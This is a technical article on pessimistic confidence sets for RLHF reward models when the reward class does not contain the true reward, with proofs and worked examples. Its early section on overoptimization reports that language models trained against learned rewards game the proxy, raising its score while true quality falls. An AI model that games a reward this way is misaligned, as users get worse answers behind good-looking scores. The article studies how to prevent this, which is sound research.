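# Pessimistic confidence sets for reward models when no reward in the class is correct

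## How pessimism uses a confidence set of rewards

A reward model is a function that assigns a number to each response a system might produce. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to human judgments and then train a language model to produce responses that score well. Because the reward model is only an estimate, a language model that optimizes it strongly can produce responses that score well but that people like less. One safeguard, called pessimism, is to keep a confidence set of all the reward functions that the data have not ruled out at a chosen confidence level, and to pick the behaviour with the highest worst-case reward over that set. The standard guarantee for pessimism assumes realizability, which means that the true reward is among the functions the learner considers. Without realizability, the guarantee no longer follows, and establishing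 how much protection remains requires separate analysis.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

In offline preference learning, the learner receives a fixed dataset and cannot collect more data. Each record holds a prompt, two responses, and a label for the one a human annotator preferred. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) treat the prompt as a state and the response as an action. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which each episode lasts one step. A policy assigns probabilities to the possible responses to each prompt, so a language model is a policy. Optimization starts from a known reference policy, which usually also generated the responses in the data.

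The Bradley–Terry model connects labels to rewards. Write $\tau$ for a prompt together with a response, and $r^*(\tau)$ for its true reward. Then

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_0)=\sigma\big(r^*(\tau_1)-r^*(\tau_0)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95%. Because these probabilities depend only on the difference in rewards, adding 10 to every reward leaves them unchanged, so comparisons carry no information about the absolute level of reward.

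To fit a reward, the learner first fixes a reward class $\mathcal G$, the set of candidate reward functions. In theoretical work this is often the set of all linear functions of given features. Zhu and colleagues take these features from a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed. Maximum likelihood then selects the reward $\hat r$ in $\mathcal G$ under which the observed labels are most probable. The learner next trains a policy with this reward. In the usual loop, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the policy samples responses, the reward model scores them, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from the reference model.

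The problem with this loop is overoptimization, in which the policy gains learned reward while losing true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that scores under the fitted reward kept rising after true performance had peaked and begun to fall. Their "true" reward was itself a fixed reward model used in place of human labels, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes as a caveat to any inference about deployed systems. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar degradation in methods such as direct preference optimization, which train on comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, a proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between training steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 0.500 to 0.333.

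An imperfect reward model does not always mislead optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant, which gives every response the wrong reward but still ranks them all correctly. Errors matter when they favour the responses that optimization selects. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), the effect of the proxy's error grows exponentially as developers relax the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

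### Two forms of pessimism

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, use a bandit with numerical rewards to isolate the statistical part of the problem. The learner averages the observed rewards of each action and picks the action with the highest average. This average is unbiased for any action chosen in advance. But an action with few observations can have a high average by luck, so picking the highest average tends to favor actions whose rewards are overestimated. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation between the policy and the estimation error.

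Suppose one action has a true mean of 0.5 and 400 observations, while a hundred others each have a true mean of 0 and one observation, all with noise of variance one. The largest of those hundred observations is about 2.5 on average. Picking the action with the highest sample mean therefore selects a worthless one almost every time, even though the data give a quite precise estimate of the good action's mean.

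A lower confidence bound (LCB) fixes this by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate. In the example, a penalty of 3.5 standard errors is 3.5 for every action seen once and 0.175 for the action seen 400 times. With probability above 95%, all 101 true means lie within these margins of their averages. When they do, the good action has an LCB of at least 0.5 − 2 × 0.175 = 0.15, so the action with the highest LCB must have a true mean of at least 0.15. Only the good action does.

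The learner needs a penalty function $\Gamma$ that, with high probability, satisfies $|\hat r(\tau)-r^*(\tau)|\le\Gamma(\tau)$ for all prompts and responses simultaneously. Jin and colleagues call this function an uncertainty quantifier. They prove that the policy with the highest penalized estimate falls short of the optimal policy by at most twice the average penalty on the optimal policy's choices. For linear rewards with features $\phi$, the penalty is $\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$, where the matrix $\Lambda$ accumulates the features seen in the data and $\beta$ sets the confidence level. This penalty is large for responses whose features point in a direction that is rare in the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that online learning algorithms usually do the opposite and add a bonus for uncertainty, because they can try uncertain options and observe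 the results. An offline learner has no way to detect before deployment that an estimate was too optimistic.

The other form of pessimism applies to whole policies. A version space is a confidence set containing every member of the reward class whose loss on the data is within a threshold of the lowest loss. For each policy, the learner finds the lowest average reward that any member of this set gives it, which is the policy's worst-case value. The learner then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value.

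An LCB can use a different unfavourable reward function for each response, whereas a version space evaluates the whole policy with the single reward function that gives it the lowest average reward. The minimum of an average is never below the average of the minima, so for the same set of rewards the version space is never more pessimistic than the LCB. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) shows that, with linear rewards, both belong to one family, indexed by the norm that defines the confidence set. The Euclidean norm gives the version space, and the maximum norm gives a generalization of the LCB that reduces to the ordinary LCB when every state-action pair has its own parameter. For every norm in the family, a policy's worst-case value equals its estimated value minus a penalty computed from the policy's average features.

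Zhu and colleagues study the case where the data are comparisons instead of numerical rewards. They prove that on some problems, the policy that is greedy for the maximum-likelihood reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 for every sample size $n>1$. Under the same coverage assumption, a pessimistic version has a shortfall that shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) still uses this construction. It assumes a linear reward, draws a confidence region around the Bradley–Terry estimate, and optimizes against the worst reward in that region.

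### The FREEHAND algorithm

Zhu and colleagues' results cover linear rewards. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the guarantee to general reward classes, including neural networks, with an algorithm called FREEHAND. They state the guarantee for trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions; a prompt with its response is the shortest kind of trajectory. FREEHAND takes as input $N$ labelled comparisons, a threshold $\zeta$, and a reference distribution $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ over trajectories.

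The algorithm begins by computing the maximum-likelihood reward $\hat r$. It then builds a version space from the likelihood:

$$\mathcal R=\Big\{r\in\mathcal G:\ \sum_{n=1}^N\log P_r(o^n)\ \ge\ \sum_{n=1}^N\log P_{\hat r}(o^n)-\zeta\Big\},$$

where $P_r(o^n)$ is the probability that reward $r$ gives to the $n$-th label. A reward stays in the set if it makes the whole collection of labels at least $e^{-\zeta}$ times as probable as the best fit does.

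The size of $\zeta$ is easiest to calculate for a finite class, with $M$ members. Take any member $r$ and divide the probability it gives to the observed labels by the probability that $r^*$ gives them. If the labels really come from $r^*$, this ratio has mean 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds $M/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/M$. The probability that any of the $M$ members has a log-likelihood more than $\log(M/\delta)$ above that of $r^*$ is then at most $\delta$, so setting $\zeta=\log(M/\delta)$ keeps the true reward in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a million candidates and $\delta=0.05$, the threshold is about 17, regardless of the number of comparisons in the dataset. For infinite classes, Zhan and colleagues replace $M$ with a bracketing number, the number of small brackets needed to enclose all the preference probabilities that the class can produce,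 and add a constant factor.

The last step is worst-case planning. FREEHAND returns

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big(J(\pi;r)-\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)]\Big),$$

where $J(\pi;r)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ when $r$ is the reward function. In words, the algorithm scores a policy by its lead over the reference, under whichever surviving reward makes that lead smallest.

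Pessimism subtracts the reference term because comparisons reveal only differences in reward between responses. A reward and a copy of it shifted down by 5 fit the labels equally well, so if both belong to the class, the confidence set contains both or neither. Without the reference term, the minimum would tend to select the reward with the lowest overall level, which the labels cannot determine, and if the class allowed every shift, each policy would have a worst-case value of minus infinity. A policy's lead over the reference does not change when the reward shifts, and the data can bound the error in that lead. Zhan and colleagues recommend taking $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ to be the distribution that generated one of the two compared responses.

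As written, the planning step is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the hard constraint on the set with a log-likelihood term in the objective, weighted by a multiplier. The reward model is then trained to give the policy a low value, with a penalty for fitting the data less well, and both the policy and the reward model are updated by gradient steps.

### What Theorem 1 promises

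The guarantee compares the learned policy with a comparator policy $\pi_{\text{comp}}$, which can be the optimal policy or any other. Zhan and colleagues assume that the Bradley–Terry model (or another increasing link function) generates the labels, that rewards in the class lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, and that $r^*\in\mathcal G$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_{\text{comp}};r^*)-J(\hat\pi;r^*)\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{c\,C^2\,\kappa^2\,\log\big(\mathcal N(1/N)/\delta\big)}{N}}.$$

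The left side is the regret, the true reward lost by using $\hat\pi$ in place of the comparator. On the right, $c$ is a universal constant and $N$ is the number of comparisons, so four times as much data roughly halves the bound. The logarithm grows with the richness of the reward class, as measured by its bracketing number $\mathcal N$. For linear rewards with $d$ features, the logarithm is proportional to $d$, up to logarithmic factors. The failure probability $\delta$ is also inside the logarithm, so a smaller $\delta$ increases the bound only slightly.

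The factor $\kappa$ is one over the smallest slope of the link function between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$. It measures how much information about reward a label can lose when the link function saturates. Under the sigmoid, a response whose reward is higher by 5 wins 99.3% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 6 wins 99.8%, so telling the two apart takes a large number of labels. For the sigmoid, $\kappa=2+e^{r_{\max}}+e^{-r_{\max}}$, which is about 5 when $r_{\max}=1$ and about 150 when $r_{\max}=5$. The required sample size grows with $\kappa^2$. When rewards have a wide range, the theorem describes how the error scales but is of little use for predicting its size.

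That leaves $C$, the coverage coefficient, which says how well the data represent the responses that the comparator produces. Let $\Delta_r$ be the amount by which a candidate reward $r$ understates the true lead of one response over another. Write $b(r)$ for the mean of $\Delta_r$ when the comparator supplies the first response and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ the second. Write $q(r)$ for its root mean square over pairs like those in the dataset, where the first response comes from a distribution $\mu_0$ and the second from a distribution $\mu_1$. Then

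$$C=\max\Big\{0,\ \sup_{r\in\mathcal G}\frac{b(r)}{q(r)}\Big\}.$$

The denominator is the typical error of $r$ on the kind of pairs in the dataset, and the numerator is its average error on the comparison relevant to the comparator. Coverage is good if no reward in the class has a small error on the data but badly undervalues the comparator.

Suppose the comparator always gives a response that $\mu_0$ produces one time in a hundred, and let $\mu_{\text{ref}}=\mu_1$. Then $C$ is at most $\sqrt{100}=10$, and since the sample size grows with $C^2$, the theorem may require a hundred times as many comparisons as with $C=1$. Structure in the class can make $C$ much smaller. For example, if the reward is linear, data on common responses also helps estimate it on rare ones. Zhan and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, which shows that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. In the worst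 case, no algorithm can beat an error of order $\sqrt{(C_{\text{tr}}-1)/N}$ once $N$ is large, where $C_{\text{tr}}$ is the largest ratio between the comparator's probability of a trajectory and the data's.

If the comparator is the reference, the numerator is zero for every $r$, and the bound becomes $J(\mu_{\text{ref}};r^*)\le J(\hat\pi;r^*)$. With the stated probability, the learned policy is then at least as good as the reference at any sample size, though training may not improve on it. This is perhaps the most attractive part of the theorem for a developer worried about overoptimization.

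### The argument in three premises

Under a reward $r$, a policy's lead over the reference is $V(\pi;r)=J(\pi;r)-\mathbb E_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r]$, and its worst-case lead is $L(\pi)=\min_{r\in\mathcal R}V(\pi;r)$. The proof of the guarantee needs three premises.

1. The confidence set contains the true reward: $r^*\in\mathcal R$.
2. The lower bound therefore holds for every policy at once, including the one the algorithm chooses: $L(\pi)\le V(\pi;r^*)$ for all $\pi$.
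3. The data cover the comparator, so that its worst-case value is not far below its true one: $V(\pi_{\text{comp}};r^*)-L(\pi_{\text{comp}})\le C\,s$, where $s$ is the largest typical error, on the data, of any reward in the set.

Premise 2 follows from premise 1, because the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any of its members. It is stated separately to emphasize that the bound holds for all policies at once. A bound that held with 95% probability for each policy separately would not be enough, because the algorithm searches through an enormous number of policies and would find ones whose bounds are wrong. With a confidence set, if $r^*$ is in the set, that single event guarantees that no policy has a lower bound above its true value, however many policies the algorithm searches.

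For premise 3, the likelihood threshold ensures that every reward in the confidence set predicts nearly the same label probabilities as $r^*$ on the data. Dividing the gap in probabilities by the smallest slope of the sigmoid bounds the gap in reward differences. Hence $s^2$ is at most a constant times $\kappa^2\log(\mathcal N(1/N)/\delta)/N$, and the definition of $C$ converts this bound on the data into a bound for the comparator.

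The regret bound then takes three lines. The reference term is the same for both policies and cancels, so the regret equals $V(\pi_{\text{comp}};r^*)-V(\hat\pi;r^*)$, and

$$\begin{aligned}
V(\pi_{\text{comp}};r^*)-V(\hat\pi;r^*)&\le V(\pi_{\text{comp}};r^*)-L(\hat\pi) &&\text{(premise 2, applied to }\hat\pi)\\
&\le V(\pi_{\text{comp}};r^*)-L(\pi_{\text{comp}}) &&(\hat\pi\text{ has the highest }L)\\
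&\le C\,s &&\text{(premise 3)}.
\end{aligned}$$

The derivation does not require the data to cover $\hat\pi$. It uses the chosen policy only through the inequality $L(\hat\pi)\le V(\hat\pi;r^*)$, and the size of the gap between the two sides does not matter. Suppose the comparator has a true lead of 0.70 and a worst-case lead of 0.60, and the algorithm picks another policy with a worst-case lead of 0.62. That policy's true lead is at least 0.62, so the regret is at most 0.08. If the data barely cover the chosen policy, its true lead may be far above 0.62, which would only lower the regret.

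A learner that maximizes the estimated reward has no protection against overvaluing the policy it chooses. Li and colleagues split such a learner's regret into three parts: how much it undervalues the comparator, how far the comparator's estimated value exceeds that of the chosen policy (never above zero, since the learner picks the maximum), and how much it overvalues the chosen policy. Overoptimization occurs in the third part. Controlling it without pessimism requires data that cover every policy the search might return. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this condition all-policy coverage and describe it as a heavy burden on the data. Pessimism makes the overvaluation zero or negative, so the regret is at most the amount by which the learner undervalues the comparator. Jiang and Xie point out that this bound can be useful even if the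 data miss the optimal policy, because it holds against any other comparator that the data cover.

The argument is this simple partly because a response ends the episode. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that in multi-step problems where the learner approximates long-run values, it may be unable to find a good policy efficiently even with a small confidence set around the true optimal value function and data that cover the optimal policy.

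Premise 1 fails when the reward class is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the true reward $r^*$. FREEHAND draws its confidence set from the class, so the set then excludes $r^*$ at every threshold $\zeta$ and every sample size. The calculation behind $\zeta$ cannot put $r^*$ in the set, because it shows only that $r^*$ fits nearly as well as the best member of the class, and $r^*$ is no longer a candidate. Premise 2 is then no longer guaranteed, because the worst-case value of the chosen policy may exceed its true value by an amount that depends on the approximation error, which is the distance from $r^*$ to the nearest member of the class.

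## What it means for the reward class to be wrong

The distance from the true reward to a reward class depends on the norm, and the nearest member of the class can differ from one norm to another. The sup norm takes the largest error over all prompts and responses. The other norms average the error over the data, so the nearest member depends on which responses the annotators compared.

### Three measures of approximation error

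In the sup norm, the approximation error of a class $\mathcal G$ is

$$\varepsilon_\infty=\min_{r\in\mathcal G}\ \sup_{\tau}\,|r(\tau)-r^*(\tau)|.$$

The member that attains this minimum is called the uniform approximator. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) uses this norm because it does not depend on the data. A reward within 0.1 of the true reward on every response is also within 0.1 on average under any policy.

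The mean-square measure averages error over the data distribution. For comparisons, the relevant error is in the difference between two rewards, so $\varepsilon_2$ is the smallest value of $q(r)$ over all $r$ in the class, where $q(r)$ is the root-mean-square error in the denominator of the coverage coefficient.

The third measure compares predicted label probabilities. If $P^*$ is the true probability that one response beats another and $P_r$ is the probability that reward $r$ predicts, then

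$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}=\min_{r\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb E_{\text{pairs}}\Big[P^*\log\frac{P^*}{P_r}+(1-P^*)\log\frac{1-P^*}{1-P_r}\Big].$$

The quantity in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the log-likelihood lost per label by predicting $P_r$ when the truth is $P^*$. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the Bradley–Terry training loss equals a constant plus a positive multiple of this average, with each pair weighted by how often it is compared in the data. The data projection for a reward model trained by maximum likelihood is therefore the minimizer of this average. For least squares on numerical ratings, it is the mean-square minimizer.

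When reward differences are small, the KL divergence is about one eighth of the squared error in the difference, so the average KL divergence is nearly proportional to the average squared error. When differences are large, the sigmoid saturates, and the same squared error produces a much smaller KL divergence. Predicting a difference of 0 when the truth is 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.111 nats per label, while predicting 5 when the truth is 6 gives 0.0018, about sixty times less.

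A small average error does not rule out a large error somewhere. Amortila and colleagues show this with a class of two members. In one version, the first member is off by 0.1 everywhere, while the second is exact on 96% of the data and off by slightly less than 0.5 on the remaining 4%. The second member's mean squared error is slightly below 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, and the first's is exactly 0.01, so least squares with unlimited data selects the second. For a policy that produces only responses from the 4%, the selected member's error is almost 0.5, which is almost five times $\varepsilon_\infty$. In general the factor can approach $\sqrt{C_\infty}$, where $C_\infty$ is the largest ratio between the policy's probability of a response and the data's.

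### A worked example

Suppose one prompt has three possible answers, short, medium and long, with true rewards 1, 0 and 3. The reward class contains every linear function of length, $a+\theta\ell$, where $\ell$ is 0, 1 and 2 for the three answers. No straight line passes through the three true rewards, so the class is misspecified. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards.

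| Answer | True reward | Uniform approximator | Data projection, three pairs equally common | Data projection, 80% short against medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0 | 0.39 | 1.79 |
| Medium | 0 | 1 | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Long | 3 | 2 | 1.87 | 1.40 |
| Largest error | – | 1 | 1.13 | 1.60 |

Comparisons do not determine the constant $a$, so each projection in the table uses the constant that minimizes its largest error. The uniform approximator has slope 1, and its errors on the three rewards are −1, +1 and −1. Any other line has an error larger than 1 in absolute value on at least one answer.

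For the data projection, setting the derivative of the expected log-likelihood to zero gives

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} w\,d\,\big[\sigma(\Delta^*)-\sigma(\theta d)\big]=0,$$

where $w$ is the pair's share of the comparisons, $d$ is the difference in length and $\Delta^*$ is the true difference in reward. With equal shares the solution is $\theta\approx0.74$. If 80% of comparisons are between the short and medium answers and the other two pairs have 10% each, $\theta\approx-0.20$, and the fitted model ranks the short answer first. A policy that trusts it earns a true reward of 1 where 3 was available. With the remainder split equally, the slope changes sign once short-against-medium comparisons make up about 72% of the data.

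The labels in this example are unbiased, and the annotators' preferences are the same under both mixes. Only the choice of which answers to compare has changed. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, find the same effect in direct preference optimization (DPO), where the limited set of policies a network can represent acts as the reward class. Their example has three responses with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. When comparisons between the first and third dominate, DPO favours the first response over the better second one, even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The trained policy's average true reward is lower than the starting policy's.

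Statisticians have long known about this dependence. Hjort (1990), in *Estimating the logistic regression equation when the model is incorrect*, notes that two laboratories studying the same phenomenon with different sampling plans estimate different parameter values unless the model is exactly right. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines misspecification as this dependence, so a model is wrong if the target of the fit changes with the distribution of the inputs.

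This also makes misspecification hard to detect from the data alone. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) points out that a wrong model is more likely to look right over a narrow range of inputs. In the example, if every comparison is between short and medium answers, a line of slope −1 predicts the labels perfectly and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero, although $\varepsilon_\infty$ is still 1. A developer who tests a reward model only on responses typical of the reference policy could miss misspecification in the same way, and optimization then moves the policy toward responses outside the tested range.

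### Sampling noise, a small class and a wrong preference model

Hjort proves that the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the "least false" parameter, which is the data projection, with a standard error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Under the 80% mix, his formula gives the slope a standard error of about $1.85/\sqrt n$. With 100 comparisons that is 0.18, so by the normal approximation the fitted slope has about a one in seven chance of being positive, which would put the long answer first. With 10,000 comparisons the standard error is 0.018 and the chance is essentially zero. More data reduces the noise around −0.20 but doesn't bring the estimate's limit any closer to a useful slope. Here more data hurts, because it makes samples that happen to give a positive slope less likely.

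The remedy for a reward class that is too small is to enlarge it. In the example, adding a squared-length feature gives the class three free parameters for three answers, so it then contains the true reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) concludes that even when the policy class contains the optimal policy, optimizing a reward learned from a class that lacks the true reward can lead to a worse policy.

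Enlarging the class does not help if the preference model is wrong, meaning that no reward function at all produces the label probabilities through Bradley–Terry. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an exact test for this, which uses the log-odds that the first response in each pair beats the second. Some reward function fits all the pairs if and only if these log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared responses. Under Bradley–Terry, each log-odds is a difference of two rewards, and these differences cancel around a cycle.

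Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards 2, 1 and 0, but annotators notice some differences more easily than others. In Xing's example, with one choice of scale, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% and B beats C 88%. The log-odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0, and they sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0 around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A. The majority favours the better response in every pair, but when the three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores put B above A, even though the class contains every possible reward function.

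Passing the test is not enough either. If annotators consistently prefer a familiar format, their labels can fit Bradley–Terry exactly, but the reward that fits them includes that preference.

Xing applied the test to 15,001 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. The votes covered 74 pairs of models. The cyclic part, which no scalar reward can represent, made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, against 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). After correcting for noise, the misfit was only about 0.0013 bits per comparison. The votes also pool many prompts and annotators, which can produce cycles even if each person's preferences on each prompt have none. The result is decent evidence that the pooled votes depart from Bradley–Terry, but only weak evidence about how much this matters for a reward model that sees the prompt.

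The sup-norm error $\varepsilon_\infty$ measures only the error due to the limits of the reward class, so it is zero for the class of all reward functions however badly Bradley–Terry fits. The KL misfit also includes the error due to Bradley–Terry itself. FREEHAND's guarantee assumes both realizability and a correct link between rewards and labels, and a larger class can restore only realizability.

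### When a wrong class does no harm

A policy needs the reward model to rank good responses above bad ones, but the reward values themselves can be wrong. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, work out when a linear class identifies the best action under any data distribution. They study a bandit with numerical rewards and fit the reward model by least squares.

Let $d$ be the number of features. For any $d$ actions with linearly independent features, exactly one parameter vector reproduces their true rewards, called an exact fit. The least-squares fit ranks the best action first under every sampling mix that gives a unique fit if and only if every exact fit ranks that action first. This is because every weighted least-squares fit is a weighted average of the exact fits, and if several parameter vectors all rank an action first, so does any weighted average of them.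 With many prompts, each exact fit must rank the best response first on every prompt.

This condition does not depend on the size of the approximation error. In one of their examples, two actions have features 3 and 1 and true rewards 20 and 18. The best linear approximation is off by 8.5, more than four times the gap of 2 between the actions' rewards. But every fitted coefficient lies between 20/3 and 18, so it is positive and the better action always ranks first.

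The condition holds if the true rewards of the three answers are changed to 0, 1 and 4. A line has two parameters, so the exact fits are the lines through each pair of points. Their slopes are 1, 2 and 3, so every line ranks the long answer first. The condition fails for the original rewards of 1, 0 and 3, because the line through the short and medium answers has slope −1.

The theorem covers numerical rewards, but in this example its conclusion also holds for comparisons. If the longer answer in every pair is truly better, each term $\sigma(\Delta^*)-\sigma(\theta d)$ is positive at $\theta=0$. The expected log-likelihood is therefore increasing at zero, and because it is concave, its maximum is at a positive slope whatever the shares $w$. For a reward model with thousands of features, the condition would be very demanding, because a single bad exact fit violates it. But a particular dataset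 has only one mix, and may give the right answer even if the condition fails, as the equal mix does in the table.

The other harmless case limits the error at each action by how bad that action is. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, call an approximation $r$ *gap-adjusted* if, for some $\rho$ with $0\le\rho<1$ and every action $\tau$,

$$|r(\tau)-r^*(\tau)|\ \le\ \rho\,\Big(\max_{\tau'}r^*(\tau')-r^*(\tau)\Big).$$

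The bracket on the right is the action's suboptimality gap. The gap is zero at the best action, so $r$ must be exactly right there. For any other action, $r$ can make up only a fraction $\rho$ of the gap, so no worse action can score higher than the best one under $r$. A weaker version requires only that every gap under $r$ lie between $1-\rho$ and $1+\rho$ times the true gap. This version suits comparisons because it allows a constant offset.

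With true rewards 0, 1 and 4, the gaps to the best reward are 4, 3 and 0. The line with values −0.8, 1.6 and 4 has errors of 0.8, 0.6 and 0, exactly one fifth of each gap, so the condition holds with $\rho=0.2$. The uniform approximator has values −0.5, 1.5 and 3.5. Its largest error is only 0.5, but it fails the strict condition because it is wrong about the best answer's reward, where the gap is 0.

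The original rewards of 1, 0 and 3 also satisfy the gap condition. The line with values 0, 1.5 and 3 has errors of 1, 1.5 and 0 against gaps of 2, 3 and 0, so $\rho=0.5$. Yet maximum likelihood on the 80% mix ranks the short answer first. The gap condition guarantees that the class contains a member with the right best action, but not that a fit to a fixed dataset will find it.

Online learners have a better guarantee. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proves that their total regret over $T$ rounds grows only like $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, whereas under a uniform error $\varepsilon$ it can grow in proportion to $\varepsilon T$. The proof for the paper's phased-elimination algorithm requires $\rho\le1/(16\sqrt d)$, about 0.044 for two features, and neither version of the three-answer example meets this condition.

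### Which reward the set should contain

Outside these harmless cases, a pessimistic learner needs some replacement for the premise that $r^*$ is in the confidence set. Suppose the set contains the uniform approximator $\bar r$. Its error is at most $\varepsilon_\infty$ on the policy's average reward and at most $\varepsilon_\infty$ on the reference's, so for every policy

$$L(\pi)\ \le\ V(\pi;\bar r)\ \le\ V(\pi;r^*)+2\varepsilon_\infty.$$

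The worst-case lead can then exceed the true lead by at most $2\varepsilon_\infty$, however the data are distributed. Containing the data projection does not guarantee this limit. Under the 80% mix, the data projection gives the long answer a lead of −0.39 over the short one, although the true lead is 2. But as data accumulate, a likelihood threshold naturally retains the data projection and can exclude the uniform approximator, as an example in the next section shows. A set containing $r^*$ itself would have to extend beyond the reward class. Should a confidence set contain the truth, the uniform approximator or the data projection?

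## How a standard confidence set loses the best approximator

FREEHAND's threshold rule guarantees only that the set keeps the true reward. When the class does not contain the true reward, a learner could use the data projection or the uniform approximator instead, but the set can lose either one. It can lose the data projection by chance when another member of the class fits almost as well, though this risk fades as data accumulate. The uniform approximator is at greater risk because the set eventually drops it if any other member fits better on average, and more data makes this more certain.

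### The likelihood-ratio step

Zhan and colleagues prove that the set keeps the true reward by comparing likelihoods. Write $P^*(o)$ for the true probability of a label $o$ on a given pair of responses, and $P_r(o)$ for the probability under a candidate reward $r$. If the true reward is in the class, then

$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac{P_r(o)}{P^*(o)}\Big]=\sum_o P^*(o)\,\frac{P_r(o)}{P^*(o)}=\sum_o P_r(o)=1.$$

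The true label probabilities weight the average and also appear in the denominator, so they cancel. The labels are independent, so the ratio for the whole dataset also has mean 1, and the calculation of $\zeta$ uses this fact to apply Markov's inequality. For infinite classes, Zhan and colleagues replace $P_r$ with the upper end of a bracket around it. These upper ends sum to at most $1+1/N$ over the possible labels, so the mean ratio over $N$ labels is at most $(1+1/N)^N\le e$.

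If the data projection $\tilde r$ is in the denominator instead, the expectation becomes $\sum_o P^*(o)P_r(o)/P_{\tilde r}(o)$, and $P^*$ no longer cancels with the denominator. The data projection has the highest expected log-likelihood in the class, so the *logarithm* of the ratio has a mean of at most zero. But Markov's inequality requires a bound on the mean of the ratio itself. A ratio that equals 3 or 1/3 with equal probability has a mean logarithm of zero and a mean of 5/3. Over ten labels the mean is $(5/3)^{10}\approx165$, and it grows exponentially with the number of labels, so the inequality soon gives no useful bound.

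The step survives if the class of label distributions is convex, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the class is also in the class. *Universal Inference* (2019), which introduced a likelihood-based confidence set that needs almost no regularity conditions, gives a short argument for this. Mix a small amount $t$ of a rival into the projection. In a convex class the mixture is also a candidate, so it cannot have a higher expected log-likelihood than the projection. The derivative at $t=0$ is therefore at most zero:

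$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb E\log\big[(1-t)P_{\tilde r}(o)+tP_r(o)\big]\Big|_{t=0}=\mathbb E\Big[\frac{P_r(o)}{P_{\tilde r}(o)}\Big]-1\le 0.$$

For example, if the true win rate is 0.5 and the class allows every win rate from 0.6 to 0.8, the projection is 0.6. The expected ratio of the candidate 0.7 to the projection is 0.5 × 0.7/0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3/0.4 ≈ 0.96.

Reward classes rarely meet this condition, because it applies to the label probabilities rather than the rewards. In the short, medium and long example, the linear rewards form a convex set, but their label probabilities do not. An equal mixture of the label probabilities for slopes 0 and 4 gives the longer answer a 74% win rate when the lengths differ by one step and 75% when they differ by two. A linear reward that matches the 74% would give 89% for two steps, so no linear reward reproduces the mixture.

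### Dropping the better of two rewards

The procedure in *Universal Inference* splits the data in half, computes a pilot estimate from one half, and keeps every candidate whose likelihood on the other half is at least $\alpha$ times the pilot's. If the model is correct, the set contains the truth with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Takatsu (2025) notes in *On the Precise Asymptotics of Universal Inference* that this guarantee does not always hold for the best approximation when the model is wrong.

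Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2025), in *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models*, give three counterexamples in which the set loses the projection. In one, the class allows an event to have probability 0 or 1/2, and the true probability is positive but far below $1/n$. The projection is 1/2, because a single occurrence would rule out 0. But the sample almost certainly contains no occurrence, so 0 fits perfectly and the set excludes 1/2. Another fits a normal distribution to data from a distribution that very rarely produces a very distant outlier. The outlier moves the projection far from zero, but a typical sample doesn't contain it.

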